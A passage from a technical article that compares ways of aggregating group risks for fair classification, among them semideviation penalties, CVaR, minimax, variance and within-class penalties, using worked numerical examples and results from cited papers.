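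This protection applies only to the loss in the objective, which is normally a surrogate loss, so a classifier with a lower hinge risk for every group could still make more errors in one of them. The protection can also be weak for a small group with low risk. If a group with a 1% share is the only one below the average, its slope at $\kappa=1$ is a hundredth of its share, so raising its risk barely increases the objective. Setting $\kappa=0.5$ keeps every group's slope to at least half its share.

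Monotonicity also does not prevent every loss to the better-off group, because training may still raise A's risk if that lowers C's. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that are not needed to help anyone, so their objection does not cover such trades, although members of A may still think their loss is too large.

The penalty doesn't address another part of the objection. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require an acceptable level of performance in every group, such as a minimum cancer detection rate. The penalty sets no such minimum. It depends on the gap between a group's risk and the average, and could leave C's risk at 0.40 if reducing it would harm the other groups too much. Because the penalty is translation invariant, it also gives a group no extra priority when every group's risk is high. A developer who considers some level of risk unacceptable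 would have to add that limit as a separate constraint.

### The penalty as a reweighting of groups

Every coherent risk measure has a second form, its dual representation. It equals the highest weighted average of the risks over some set $\mathcal M$ of possible reweightings:

$$R(L)=\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\ \sum_s p_s\,m_s\,L_s.$$

The group multiplier $m_s$ is the factor by which the aggregator raises or lowers group $s$'s influence on training relative to its share. The share-weighted average of the multipliers is always 1, so raising one group's influence lowers another's. According to Royset, an aggregator with this kind of representation is monotone exactly when no multiplier in the set is negative. With a negative multiplier, the objective would fall as the group's risk rose.

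For the average plus the upper semideviation, Dentcheva and Tian give the set explicitly. Each multiplier has the form

$$m_s=1+\zeta_s-\bar\zeta,\qquad \zeta_s\ge0,$$

where $\bar\zeta$ is the share-weighted average of the $\zeta_s$. At order 1, no $\zeta_s$ may exceed $\kappa$. At order 2, the root mean square of the $\zeta_s$, again weighted by shares, may not exceed $\kappa$. Substituting this form into the weighted average gives

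$$\sum_s p_s\,m_s\,L_s=\bar L+\sum_s p_s\,\zeta_s\,(L_s-\bar L).$$

At order 1, this is largest when $\zeta_s=\kappa$ for every group above the average and 0 for every group below it. The average $\bar\zeta$ is then $\kappa a$, so the multipliers are

$$m_s=\begin{cases}1+\kappa(1-a) & \text{above the average},\\ 1-\kappa a & \text{below the average}.\end{cases}$$

These are the slopes found earlier, divided by the groups' shares. At order 2, the sum is largest when $\zeta_s$ is proportional to the group's excess, which gives

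$$m_s=1+\kappa\,\frac{(L_s-\bar L)_+-\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the upper semideviations of orders 1 and 2. In the running example they are 0.036 and 0.079. With $\kappa=1$, the results are as follows, with each group's weight equal to its share times its multiplier.

| Group | Share | Multiplier, order 1 | Weight, order 1 | Multiplier, order 2 | Weight, order 2 |
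|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 0.315 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 3.58 | 0.358 |

Using the order-1 weights, the average of the three risks is $0.36\times0.10+0.48\times0.20+0.16\times0.40=0.196$, exactly the objective calculated earlier from the penalty.

With the order-1 multipliers, a mistake on a member of C counts 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7, times as much as a mistake on a member of A. Avoiding one mistake in C therefore lowers the objective even if it causes two more in A, but not if it causes three. At order 2 the ratio is about 6.6. These ratios hold only for small changes in the group risks, because the multipliers depend on those risks and change during training. If B's risk fell to 0.14, the average would be 0.142 and only C would be above it. The order-1 multipliers would then be 1.9 for C and 0.9 for both A and B.

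At order 1, the penalty cannot quite double a group's influence. The multiplier for a group above the average is 1 plus $\kappa$ times the share of the population below the average, and that share is less than 1 because it excludes the group itself. A 1% minority can therefore have at most 1.99% of the weight in training. The multiplier doesn't depend on how far the group is above the average, so B and C have the same multiplier even though C's excess is six times as large.

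The order-2 penalty gives more weight to groups with larger excesses. If a group with share $p$ is the only one above the average, its multiplier is $1+\kappa(1-p)/\sqrt p$, or 10.9 for a 1% minority at $\kappa=1$. A group above the average can also have a multiplier below 1, when its excess is smaller than $\sigma_1$. If B's risk were 0.19 instead of 0.20, its excess would be 0.033 and $\sigma_1$ would be 0.0342, so B's multiplier would be just under 1 and the objective would shift weight towards C.

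With uniform weights, the multipliers apply to equal starting weights instead of shares. In the running example, only C is then above the average, and its order-1 multiplier is 1.67. Uniform weights raise C's weight from 0.1 to 0.33, and the penalty then raises it to 0.56, so most of the proportional increase comes from the uniform weights.

The dual representation suggests another justification for the penalty. The order-1 objective of 0.196 is the average risk that the same classifier would have in a population made up of 36% A, 48% B and 16% C. This is the highest average risk among all populations in which no group's multiplier exceeds another's by more than $\kappa$. Royset notes more generally that a risk-averse decision maker and a risk-neutral one who is unsure of the probabilities can end up solving the same problem. A developer who is unsure who will use a classifier therefore has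 a reason to penalise gaps even without a view about fairness. The guarantee covers changes in the groups' proportions, but not changes within a group that alter its risk.

### When two groups reach exact equality

The semideviation penalty can make two groups' risks exactly equal at a moderate $\kappa$, because its slope does not shrink as the gap between them narrows. At order 1, the worse-off group keeps its higher multiplier until the risks are equal. If its risk then fell further, the other group would be worse off and would get the higher multiplier.

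Suppose ordinary training leaves a group with share $p$ worse off than the other. Let $x$ be the total loss added to the other group for each unit of total loss removed from the worse-off group. With a convex loss, $x$ normally rises as the gap narrows, because the cheapest improvements come first. Removing one unit lowers the objective as long as the worse-off group's multiplier is greater than $x$ times the other group's. Training therefore reaches exact equality if, at the point of equal risk,

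$$x\le\frac{1+\kappa(1-p)}{1-\kappa p}\quad\text{at order 1},\qquad x\le\frac{1+\kappa(1-p)/\sqrt p}{1-\kappa\sqrt p}\quad\text{at order 2}.$$

The table shows the highest price $x$ at which training still closes the gap completely.

| Share of the worse-off group | Order 1, κ = 0.5 | Order 1, κ = 1 | Order 2, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.67 | 3.00 | 5.83 |
| 10% | 1.53 | 2.11 | 5.62 |
| 1% | 1.50 | 2.01 | 12.1 |

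For a small minority at order 1, the gap closes completely only if removing the last unit of loss from the minority adds at most about two units to the majority's loss.

This condition does not hold in the earlier example from Hashimoto and colleagues, where training chooses a single number $\theta$ for a 90% majority and a 10% minority. At $\theta=0$ the risks are equal and a small shift changes each person's loss by the same amount, so $x=0.9/0.1=9$. The penalty narrows the gap in risk but leaves much of it.

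| Objective | θ | Majority risk | Minority risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Order 1, κ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Order 2, κ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 0.68 |
| Equal risks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the minority made up at least 29.3% of the population, the order-1 penalty with $\kappa=1$ would produce exactly equal risks. With a 10% minority, equal risks require each group to have a weight of 0.5, which means a multiplier of 5 for the minority and 0.56 for the majority. At order 1 the multipliers can differ by at most $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ must be at least 4.44, but with these shares the objective is monotone only up to $\kappa=1.11$. A developer who wanted exact equality here would therefore need a higher order or an aggregator that allows larger multipliers, such as one that minimises the highest group risk.

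## Other ways to aggregate group risks

The order-1 penalty cannot quite double a small group's influence on training. Other aggregators can multiply it by five or ten, and some give low-risk groups no influence. CVaR and the worst-group risk focus on the groups with the highest risks, while the variance, the semivariance and pairwise gaps measure how much risks differ between groups.

### CVaR: the worst-served part of the population

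Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst tail of a distribution. For group risks, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average risk of the worst-served fraction $1-\alpha$ of the population. With $\alpha=0.8$ in the running example, the worst-served 20% consists of group C (10% of the population, with a risk of 0.40) and a third of group B (another 10%, with a risk of 0.20), so CVaR is 0.30.

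Williamson and Menon chose CVaR for their own experiments. They minimise it with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{\rho}\ \Big\{\rho+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_s p_s\,(L_s-\rho)_+\Big\}.$$

The best $\rho$ is the threshold that separates the worst-served fraction from everyone else. In the example, this is B's risk of 0.20, and the formula gives $0.20+(0.1\times0.20)/0.2=0.30$. A $\rho$ of 0.16 would give 0.34, and a $\rho$ of 0.30 would give 0.35. Training can search for the classifier and $\rho$ together, and this joint problem is convex if the group risks are convex.

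As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the tail grows to include everyone and CVaR becomes the average risk, 0.16. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the worst-group risk, 0.40. In the running example it is already 0.40 at $\alpha=0.9$, when only C is left in the tail. Williamson and Menon connect these limits to political philosophy. John Rawls's maximin principle gives priority to the worst-off, which corresponds to minimising the worst-group risk. John Harsanyi's impartial observer would minimise the average risk, with every group weighted equally.

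With $n$ groups of equal size, CVaR averages the worst $n(1-\alpha)$ of them, adding a fraction of the next group if that number is not whole. Williamson and Menon give the count as $n\alpha$, rounded up, which does not fit their own limits. With ten groups and $\alpha=0.9$, their count would mean averaging the worst nine groups instead of the worst one, so a developer who raised $\alpha$ to protect the worst-off group would move towards the plain average. The correct count follows from a formula in *Superquantiles at Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022), which limits each group's weight to at most $1/(n(1-\alpha))$. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) use $\alpha$ for the size of the tail, so their 0.2 is Williamson and Menon's 0.8.

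CVaR can raise a group's multiplier as high as $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 5 when $\alpha=0.8$. In the earlier example with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, making the risks exactly equal required a multiplier of 5 for the minority. CVaR with $\alpha=0.8$ therefore equalises the risks, unlike the order-1 penalty.

CVaR gives the groups in the tail extra weight by giving the groups outside it none. In the running example, A's risk could double to 0.20 and CVaR would still be 0.30. This does not violate monotonicity, because the score does not fall, but minimising CVaR can therefore leave A worse off than necessary with no gain to anyone.

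Dentcheva and Tian offer a mix that avoids this problem:

$$(1-\kappa)\,\bar L+\kappa\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L).$$

With $\kappa=0.5$ and a 20% tail, its value in the running example is 0.23. A keeps a multiplier of 0.5, while B's is 1.33 and C's is 3.

The order-1 objective is a mix of the same kind. If $a$ is the share of the population in groups above the average risk, the objective gives a weight of $\kappa a$ to the CVaR of those groups and $1-\kappa a$ to the average risk. In the running example $a$ is 0.4 and the CVaR of B and C together is 0.25, so at $\kappa=1$ the objective is $0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.25=0.196$, as before. In Dentcheva and Tian's mix the developer chooses the size of the tail, whereas under the order-1 penalty the group risks determine it.

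### Minimising the worst-group risk

The main rival to penalising the spread is minimax fairness, which seeks the classifier whose highest group risk is as low as possible:

$$\min_f\ \max_s\ L_s(f).$$

In the running example this maximum is 0.40, and all the weight falls on group C, whose multiplier is 10.

A toy regression by Laguel and colleagues shows how minimising the worst-group risk can raise the average error. Four of five equal-sized groups followed one curve and the fifth followed another. Ordinary least squares left an average error of 4.59 for the four groups and 17.76 for the fifth. Minimising CVaR, at a level where it equals the worst-group risk for five groups, changed these errors to 10.87 and 11.46 and raised the average over everyone from 7.2 to 11.0.

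On its own, the worst-group risk, like CVaR, can ignore improvements for groups with lower risk. If C's risk cannot fall below 0.40, a classifier that gives A a risk of 0.39 scores as well as one that gives A a risk of 0.10. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) therefore also require the classifier to lie on the Pareto frontier, a condition they call "no unnecessary harm".

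Martinez and colleagues also prove that no group does better under a classifier with equal group risks than under the minimax classifier. If some classifier gives every group the same risk $r$, then the minimax classifier, which minimises the worst-group risk, gives no group a risk above $r$. They also explain why the Pareto frontier may contain no classifier with equal risks. For two common losses and unlimited data, they split each group's risk into a minimum, which depends on how predictable the group's outcomes are, and an excess that comes from sharing one classifier with other groups. Reweighting can reduce only the excess.

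Their algorithm trains a classifier with one set of group weights, shifts weight towards the groups with the highest risks, retrains, and keeps the best result. They tested it on clinical notes from intensive care, where the task was to predict which patients would die. The eight groups combined age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, and ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the data.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Largest gap |
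|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Minimax, then adjustment towards equal accuracy | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Most of the improvement for the worst group came from sampling the groups equally, and minimax training added about six points. The last row shows the post-processing approach of Hardt and colleagues, which narrowed the gap but lowered average accuracy by almost four points and did not help the worst group.

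Repeated retraining is slow. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M2FGB*, build the minimax aim into gradient boosting, a method that forms a classifier from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar L+\lambda\,\max_s L_s,$$

which is Dentcheva and Tian's mix with the tail shrunk to the worst group. With $\lambda=0.5$ it equals 0.28 in the running example. Before adding each tree, the algorithm calculates every group's loss and moves weight towards the worst-served groups. It then fits the tree to the reweighted errors, so a single training run is enough. Pereira and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ never widens the difference between the worst-group risk and the average risk. The average term also restores an incentive to reduce the risks of other groups once the worst group can improve no further.

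Training took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long as ordinary boosting on four datasets. The algorithm of Martinez and colleagues took 11 to 28 times as long on three of them, and Pereira and colleagues did not run it on the fourth, the largest. Pereira and colleagues paired that algorithm with logistic regression, so the comparison is not only between ways of aggregating risks.

On a sample of Brazilian exam results with eight groups by race and gender, setting $\lambda=0.5$ and applying the worst-group term to people whose true label was positive raised the worst group's true positive rate to nearly 0.75 on the training data. With ordinary boosting, it never exceeded 0.5. Elsewhere, when $\lambda$ was near 1, each new tree learned almost entirely from one group, which harmed training on the smaller datasets. When the tuning procedure gave high priority to the worst group's true positive rate, it selected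 classifiers that predicted "positive" for everyone on three of the four datasets, since that makes every group's rate 1.

### Lowest worst-group risk or smallest spread

Martinez and colleagues point out that with two groups, the classifier on the Pareto frontier with the smallest gap between group risks also has the lowest worst-group risk, but with three or more groups these can be different classifiers. Suppose a developer must choose between two classifiers for three groups of equal size.

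| | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of group 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Risk of group 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Risk of group 3 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Average risk | 0.233 | 0.240 |
| Worst-group risk | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Largest gap | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Upper semideviation, order 1 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Objective at order 1, κ = 1 | 0.278 | 0.267 |
| CVaR of the worst two groups | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Neither classifier is better for every group. Compared with P, Q lowers risk by 0.10 for group 2, but raises it by 0.10 for group 1, which had a much lower risk under P, and by 0.02 for group 3. The minimax rule selects P because Q raises the highest risk from 0.30 to 0.32. CVaR over the worst two groups selects Q, as does the order-1 penalty when $\kappa$ is above 0.375.

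The minimax rule would reject Q even if group 3's risk rose only to 0.301, because no benefit to another group can make up for a loss to the worst-off group. It can also accept large losses to other groups for a small gain to the worst-off. In the running example, a classifier that lowered C's risk from 0.40 to 0.39 and raised A's from 0.10 to 0.39 would improve the worst-group risk but more than double the average risk, from 0.16 to 0.333. The penalised objective allows gains to one group to offset losses to another, so it can accept a loss to the worst-off group, as it does with Q. Minimax suits harms so serious that the worst-off group's risk should come first almost regardless of the effect on other groups, but it is hard to defend for more ordinary errors.

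### Variance and semivariance

Two other penalties use squared deviations from the average risk. The variance counts deviations in both directions, and the semivariance counts only those above the average:

$$\bar L+\beta\sum_s p_s\,(L_s-\bar L)^2,\qquad \bar L+\beta\sum_s p_s\,(L_s-\bar L)_+^2.$$

In the running example, the variance is 0.0084 and the semivariance, the square of the order-2 semideviation, is 0.00624. If the penalty omits the square root, a suitable $\beta$ depends on the scale of the losses.

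Malekmohammadi and Yu (2024), in *Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning*, tested both. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data. Here each client is a group. The standard method, FedAvg, minimises the clients' average loss, weighted by how much data each holds.

Under the variance penalty, a group's multiplier is $1+2\beta(L_s-\bar L)$. Under the semivariance penalty it is

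$$1+2\beta\,\big((L_s-\bar L)_+-\sigma_1\big),$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the order-1 semideviation. With $\beta=1$, group A's multiplier is 0.88 under the variance and 0.93 under the semivariance. Malekmohammadi and Yu argue from formulas like these that the semivariance does not suppress well-performing clients. In fact it suppresses them less severely if they are far below the average loss, but more severely if they are only just below it. A group with a risk of 0.15 would have a multiplier of 0.98 under the variance, but roughly the same 0.93 as A under the semivariance.

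Both penalties also need a cap on $\beta$ to keep every multiplier positive. In the running example the caps are 8.3 for the variance and 13.9 for the semivariance, but they change with the group risks during training, so no fixed $\beta$ is certain to stay below them. Malekmohammadi and Yu chose $\beta=0.5$ on one image dataset. With that value, the variance penalty gives a client a negative weight if its loss is more than 1 below the average, which is possible with the loss they used.

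Squaring also makes the penalty lose its effect as two groups' risks approach each other, because their multipliers both approach 1. Training therefore stops short of exact equality unless ordinary training would have reached it anyway. The order-2 semideviation, which keeps the square root, does not have this limitation.

### Can pressing on the worst-off lower the average?

Malekmohammadi and Yu's main argument is that existing methods put so much weight on the worst-served clients that performance falls overall. They used three image-recognition datasets, each divided very unevenly among 50 clients, and a next-word prediction task with 20 clients. Compared with FedAvg, the semivariance penalty raised the average accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients on all four:

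- from 18.9% to 27.1% on CIFAR-10
- from 11.1% to 11.9% on CIFAR-100
- from 56.9% to 58.0% on CINIC-10
- from 27.1% to 30.3% on next-word prediction.

For CIFAR-100, they also split the clients into those that FedAvg had served worse than average and those it had served better. The table gives the change in test accuracy relative to FedAvg, in percentage points.

| Aggregator | Clients below average | Clients above average | All clients |
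|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-client loss | +0.56 | −3.50 | −1.22 |
| CVaR over clients | +0.14 | −4.31 | −1.81 |
| Pairwise gaps | +0.86 | −2.03 | −0.40 |
| Variance | +1.11 | −0.94 | +0.21 |
| Semivariance | +1.47 | −0.42 | +0.64 |

(The paper counts 22 clients below the average and 28 above it, but the last column is consistent with the other two only if those numbers are the other way round.)

The two aggregators that concentrate on the tail lowered performance for the well-served clients by several points and barely improved it for the others. This supports the argument, since a client with no weight contributes nothing to the shared model, and no client benefits from what the model could have learned from its data.

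The gains in average accuracy are harder to interpret. FedAvg already minimises the average training loss, so a penalty cannot reduce that loss further. The gains must come from something else, such as better performance on new data or a difference in weighting, since the reported average counts every client equally while FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have. Tuning may also contribute, because in next-word prediction the three methods with the best results for the worst-served tenth of clients were the only three trained at a learning rate of 0.5, while FedAvg used 0.2. Not every client benefited. On CIFAR-100, about 53% of the well-served clients lost accuracy under the semivariance penalty, and the lowest client accuracy was 9.1%, compared with 10.4% under FedAvg.

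### Gaps between every pair

The "pairwise gaps" row refers to *GIFAIR-FL* (2021), a federated method that penalises the spread in average loss among groups of clients by adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute gaps between all pairs of groups. In the running example the gaps are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, which sum to 0.60. The pairwise sum discussed earlier multiplied each gap by both groups' shares and came to 0.042.

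Without those shares, a group's extra weight depends only on the rank of its risk, so a one-point gap between groups affects the weights as much as a thirty-point gap. Each group gains $\lambda$ for every group with a lower risk and loses $\lambda$ for every group with a higher one. C gains $2\lambda$, A loses $2\lambda$, and B's weight stays the same.

To keep every weight nonnegative under any ranking, $\lambda$ must be at most the smallest group's share divided by $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of groups. This limit is 0.05 in the running example. One very small group can therefore force a weak penalty on all the others. In Malekmohammadi and Yu's experiments, the largest permitted $\lambda$ performed best on every dataset among the values they tried, so the limit may have worsened the method's results.

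### The aggregators side by side

The table below applies each aggregator to the running example with share weights. The values in the second column are on different scales of severity, so a higher value does not mean a fairer objective. The group multipliers in the last three columns are more informative.

| Aggregator | Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.160 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
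| Average + semideviation, order 1, κ = 1 | 0.196 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Average + semideviation, order 2, κ = 1 | 0.239 | 0.54 | 1.05 | 3.58 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.300 | 0 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Half average, half CVaR | 0.230 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Worst-group risk | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| M²FGB, λ = 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| Average + variance, β = 1 | 0.168 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
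| Average + semivariance, β = 1 | 0.166 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Average + share-weighted pairwise gaps, κ = 1 | 0.202 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| GIFAIR, λ = 0.05 | 0.190 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

M²FGB gives extra weight only to the worst group, so B has less influence than in ordinary training even though its risk is twice A's. The order-1 penalty treats B and C alike, even though C's risk is higher. Order 2 and the half-and-half mix both give C at least twice B's multiplier while leaving A at least half its usual influence. The mix requires the developer to choose the size of the tail as well as $\kappa$, and a tail no larger than C's share would turn it into the M²FGB objective. Order 2 requires choosing only $\kappa$, and any value up to 1 is safe whatever the group risks are.

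## Applying the penalty within each class

Every aggregator described so far starts from a single risk for each group. For a lender, that risk combines the mistakes of refusing people who would repay and approving people who would default. Two groups can therefore have the same risk even if the lender makes very different mistakes about their members.

### Equal risk without equal opportunity

Suppose a lender's classifier assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 200 in each group would repay.

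| | Would repay but refused | Would default but approved | Error rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 10% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 0 of 200 | 100 of 800 | 10% | 100% |

Both group risks are 0.10, so the penalty is zero for any order and any $\kappa$. Yet the classifier rejects half the good applicants in group 1 and none in group 2, so the EO-ratio is 0.5.

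The remedy is to compare groups only among people with the same true label. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) call equal group risks "risk parity" and the stricter requirement of equal group risks within each label "conditional risk parity". With two classes and the zero-one loss, conditional risk parity is the same as equalised odds. In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues compare risks only among people with the positive label, as equal opportunity does, and allow the two groups' risks to differ by a chosen tolerance. In the table, the two groups' risks are 0.5 and 0 among people who would repay, and 0 and 0.125 among people who would default.

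Flawed data collection is another reason to condition on the label. Maity and colleagues consider training data that lacks some positive examples from a disadvantaged group. If half of group 1's good applicants, chosen at random, never entered the lender's data, the group's measured error rate would fall from 10% to 50 in 900, or 5.6%. The classifier would be no better for anyone in the group, and its risk would still be 0.5 for good applicants and 0 for the others.

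### A loss for several classes

Dentcheva and Tian call their classifier CNACR, short for "classification with nonlinear aggregation of contextual risks". It uses a loss from *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines* (Crammer and Singer, 2001). Crammer and Singer train the whole classifier at once, whereas most earlier methods split a problem with several classes into many two-class problems.

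The classifier computes a linear score $\psi_j(x)=\langle v^j,x\rangle-\gamma_j$ for each class $j$ and predicts the class with the highest score. For a person whose true class is $i$, the loss is

$$z=\max\Big\{0,\ 1+\max_{j\ne i}\psi_j(x)-\psi_i(x)\Big\}.$$

The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is at least 1. Suppose a person's scores for three classes are 2.0, 1.4 and −0.5. If the first class is the true one, the prediction is right but the margin is 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. The loss is 1.6 if the second class is the true one and 3.5 if the third is. With two classes, this is the hinge loss applied to the difference between the two scores.

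Equation 14 in Dentcheva and Tian's 2026 paper swaps the two scores, so a developer who coded it as printed would penalise confident correct predictions. The 2025 paper has them in the right order.

### Three levels of aggregation

A context is a combination of a true class and a group, such as "would repay, group 1". CNACR computes a contextual risk for each context, combines these risks within each class, and then combines the results across classes.

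At the inner level, the contextual risk $V(c,s)$ summarises the losses of the people in class $c$ and group $s$. It can be their average loss, or the average plus $\kappa_{\text{inner}}$ times an upper semideviation taken over individuals instead of groups. At the middle level, the penalty applies to the groups within a class. With two groups and order 1, the class risk is

$$W(c)=p_{c,1}V(c,1)+p_{c,2}V(c,2)+\kappa_{\text{mid}}\,p_{c,1}\,p_{c,2}\,\big|V(c,1)-V(c,2)\big|,$$

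where $p_{c,s}$ is the share of class $c$ that belongs to group $s$. At the outer level, the same formula combines two classes. If class A has population share $\pi$ and class B makes up the rest, the objective is

$$R=\pi\,W(A)+(1-\pi)\,W(B)+\kappa_{\text{out}}\,\pi\,(1-\pi)\,\big|W(A)-W(B)\big|.$$

With more groups or classes, the general formula for the upper semideviation replaces the absolute gaps.

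With the zero-one loss and $\kappa_{\text{inner}}=0$, $\kappa_{\text{mid}}=1$ and $\kappa_{\text{out}}=0.5$, the lender's classifier has an average risk of 0.25 among people who would repay. The gap between the groups adds 0.125, for a class risk of 0.375. Among people who would default, the average is 0.0625 and the gap adds 0.031, for a class risk of 0.094. Weighting the classes by their shares of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.15, compared with an average risk of 0.10. The outer penalty adds 0.0225, so the objective is 0.1725.

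As before, the penalties amount to a reweighting. Each context's multiplier is the product of a multiplier from the middle level and one from the outer level.

| Context | Share | Risk | Middle multiplier | Outer multiplier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, group 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.10 |
| Would repay, group 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Would default, group 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
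| Would default, group 2 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |

Each group gets more weight in the class where its risk is higher. Wrongly refusing a good applicant now counts three times as much in group 1 as in group 2, although the two groups have the same overall error rate.

Only the middle weight directly addresses unfairness between groups. The inner weight gives more influence to individuals whose losses are above the average for their context. The outer weight discourages training from neglecting a whole class, which the middle weight cannot do. For example, a lender who refused everyone would treat the groups identically and incur no middle penalty. But the class risks would be 1 and 0, so the outer penalty would add 0.08. Dentcheva and Tian used a plain average at the outer level in their 2025 example and added the outer penalty in 2026.

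Weighting each class by its share weakens the protection of equal opportunity when positives are rare. In the example, the gap of 0.5 in true positive rates and the gap of 0.125 in false positive rates each add 0.025 to the objective before the outer penalty. A gap of the same size would count four times as much among people who would default as among those who would repay, because there are four times as many of them. A developer who cares mainly about equal opportunity could give the positive class a larger weight than its share.

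### An earlier penalty without the shares

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) had already penalised gaps within classes in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*. For each group within each class, their objective adds $\lambda$ times the absolute difference between the group's average loss in that class and the average loss of the whole class. With two groups, this adds $\lambda$ times the gap between the groups' average losses in each class, whatever the size of the class or the groups, so a gap in a rare positive class is penalised as heavily as an equal gap in a common class.

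The drawback is that the penalty can reward harming the better-off group. A context's weight in training is its share of the data, plus $\lambda$ if its group is the worse-off one in its class or minus $\lambda$ if it is the better-off one. In the lender's case, good applicants from group 2 make up a tenth of the data, so any $\lambda$ above 0.1 would give them a negative weight, and refusing more of them would lower the objective. Shen and colleagues present the unlimited range of weights as an advantage because it gives more flexibility in trading performance for fairness. It also allows levelling down, which CNACR's caps prevent.

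The test task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, with the writers grouped by whether they used African American or Standard American English. In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets were happy and 80% of the Standard American English tweets were sad, but the test data was balanced. The fairness measure is the root mean square, over the two classes, of the gap in true positive rates between the groups.

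| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 40.2 points |
| Reweighting to balance the contexts | 76.2% | 14.7 points |
| Penalty within classes | 75.0% | 10.8 points |
| Penalty relative to the overall average loss | 75.2% | 11.5 points |

Reweighting alone removed most of the gap. Adding the penalty within each class narrowed it by about four more points and lowered accuracy by one point. The last method compares every context with the average loss over all the data, so it also penalises differences between classes. CNACR gives differences within classes and differences between classes separate weights.

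### Why the composition stays coherent

Dentcheva and Tian prove that if the risk measures at all three levels are coherent, so is their composition. They show that each property passes from one level to the next. For monotonicity, if no person's loss falls, then no contextual risk falls, so no class risk falls, and so the total does not fall. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk at each level, and multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk at each level by that number.

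Convexity takes one more step. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the contextual risks in a class for two lists of losses, and let $V_3$ be those for a blend of the lists in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Convexity at the inner level gives $V_3\le\alpha V_1+(1-\alpha)V_2$ in every context. If $\varrho$ is the middle aggregator, then

$$\varrho(V_3)\ \le\ \varrho\big(\alpha V_1+(1-\alpha)V_2\big)\ \le\ \alpha\,\varrho(V_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\varrho(V_2).$$

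The first inequality holds because $\varrho$ is monotone and the second because it is convex. The same argument applies at the outer level. An aggregator that is convex but not monotone, such as the average plus twice the standard deviation, could violate the first inequality.

A developer can therefore set each of the three weights anywhere from 0 to 1, without checking how they interact, and raising anyone's loss will never lower the objective. The training problem is also convex, because each person's loss is the largest of several linear functions of the classifier's parameters. This means the decomposition method described in the next section can solve it.

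The composition also limits how much the penalties can increase a person's weight. At order 1, each level multiplies the weight by less than 1 plus that level's $\kappa$. With the $\kappa$ values Dentcheva and Tian use in their 2026 experiments (0.1, 1 and 0.5), each person's weight stays below $1.1\times2\times1.5=3.3$ times its original value.

The aggregators can differ between classes. A lender concerned only with equal opportunity could set $\kappa_{\text{mid}}$ to 0 for people who would default and keep it at 1 for people who would repay. CVaR can replace the semideviation at any level.

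### Different mistakes with the same risk

Dentcheva and Tian define a classifier as fair if, for people with the same true class, the distribution of predictions does not depend on the group:

$$P(\hat Y=k\mid G=s,\,Y=c)=P(\hat Y=k\mid G=t,\,Y=c)\quad\text{for all classes } k,\,c \text{ and groups } s,\,t.$$

This is equalised odds as Hardt and colleagues originally defined it, although the paper describes it as a generalisation to several classes. Hardt and colleagues required the prediction and the group to be independent given the true outcome, and noted that this covers several classes.

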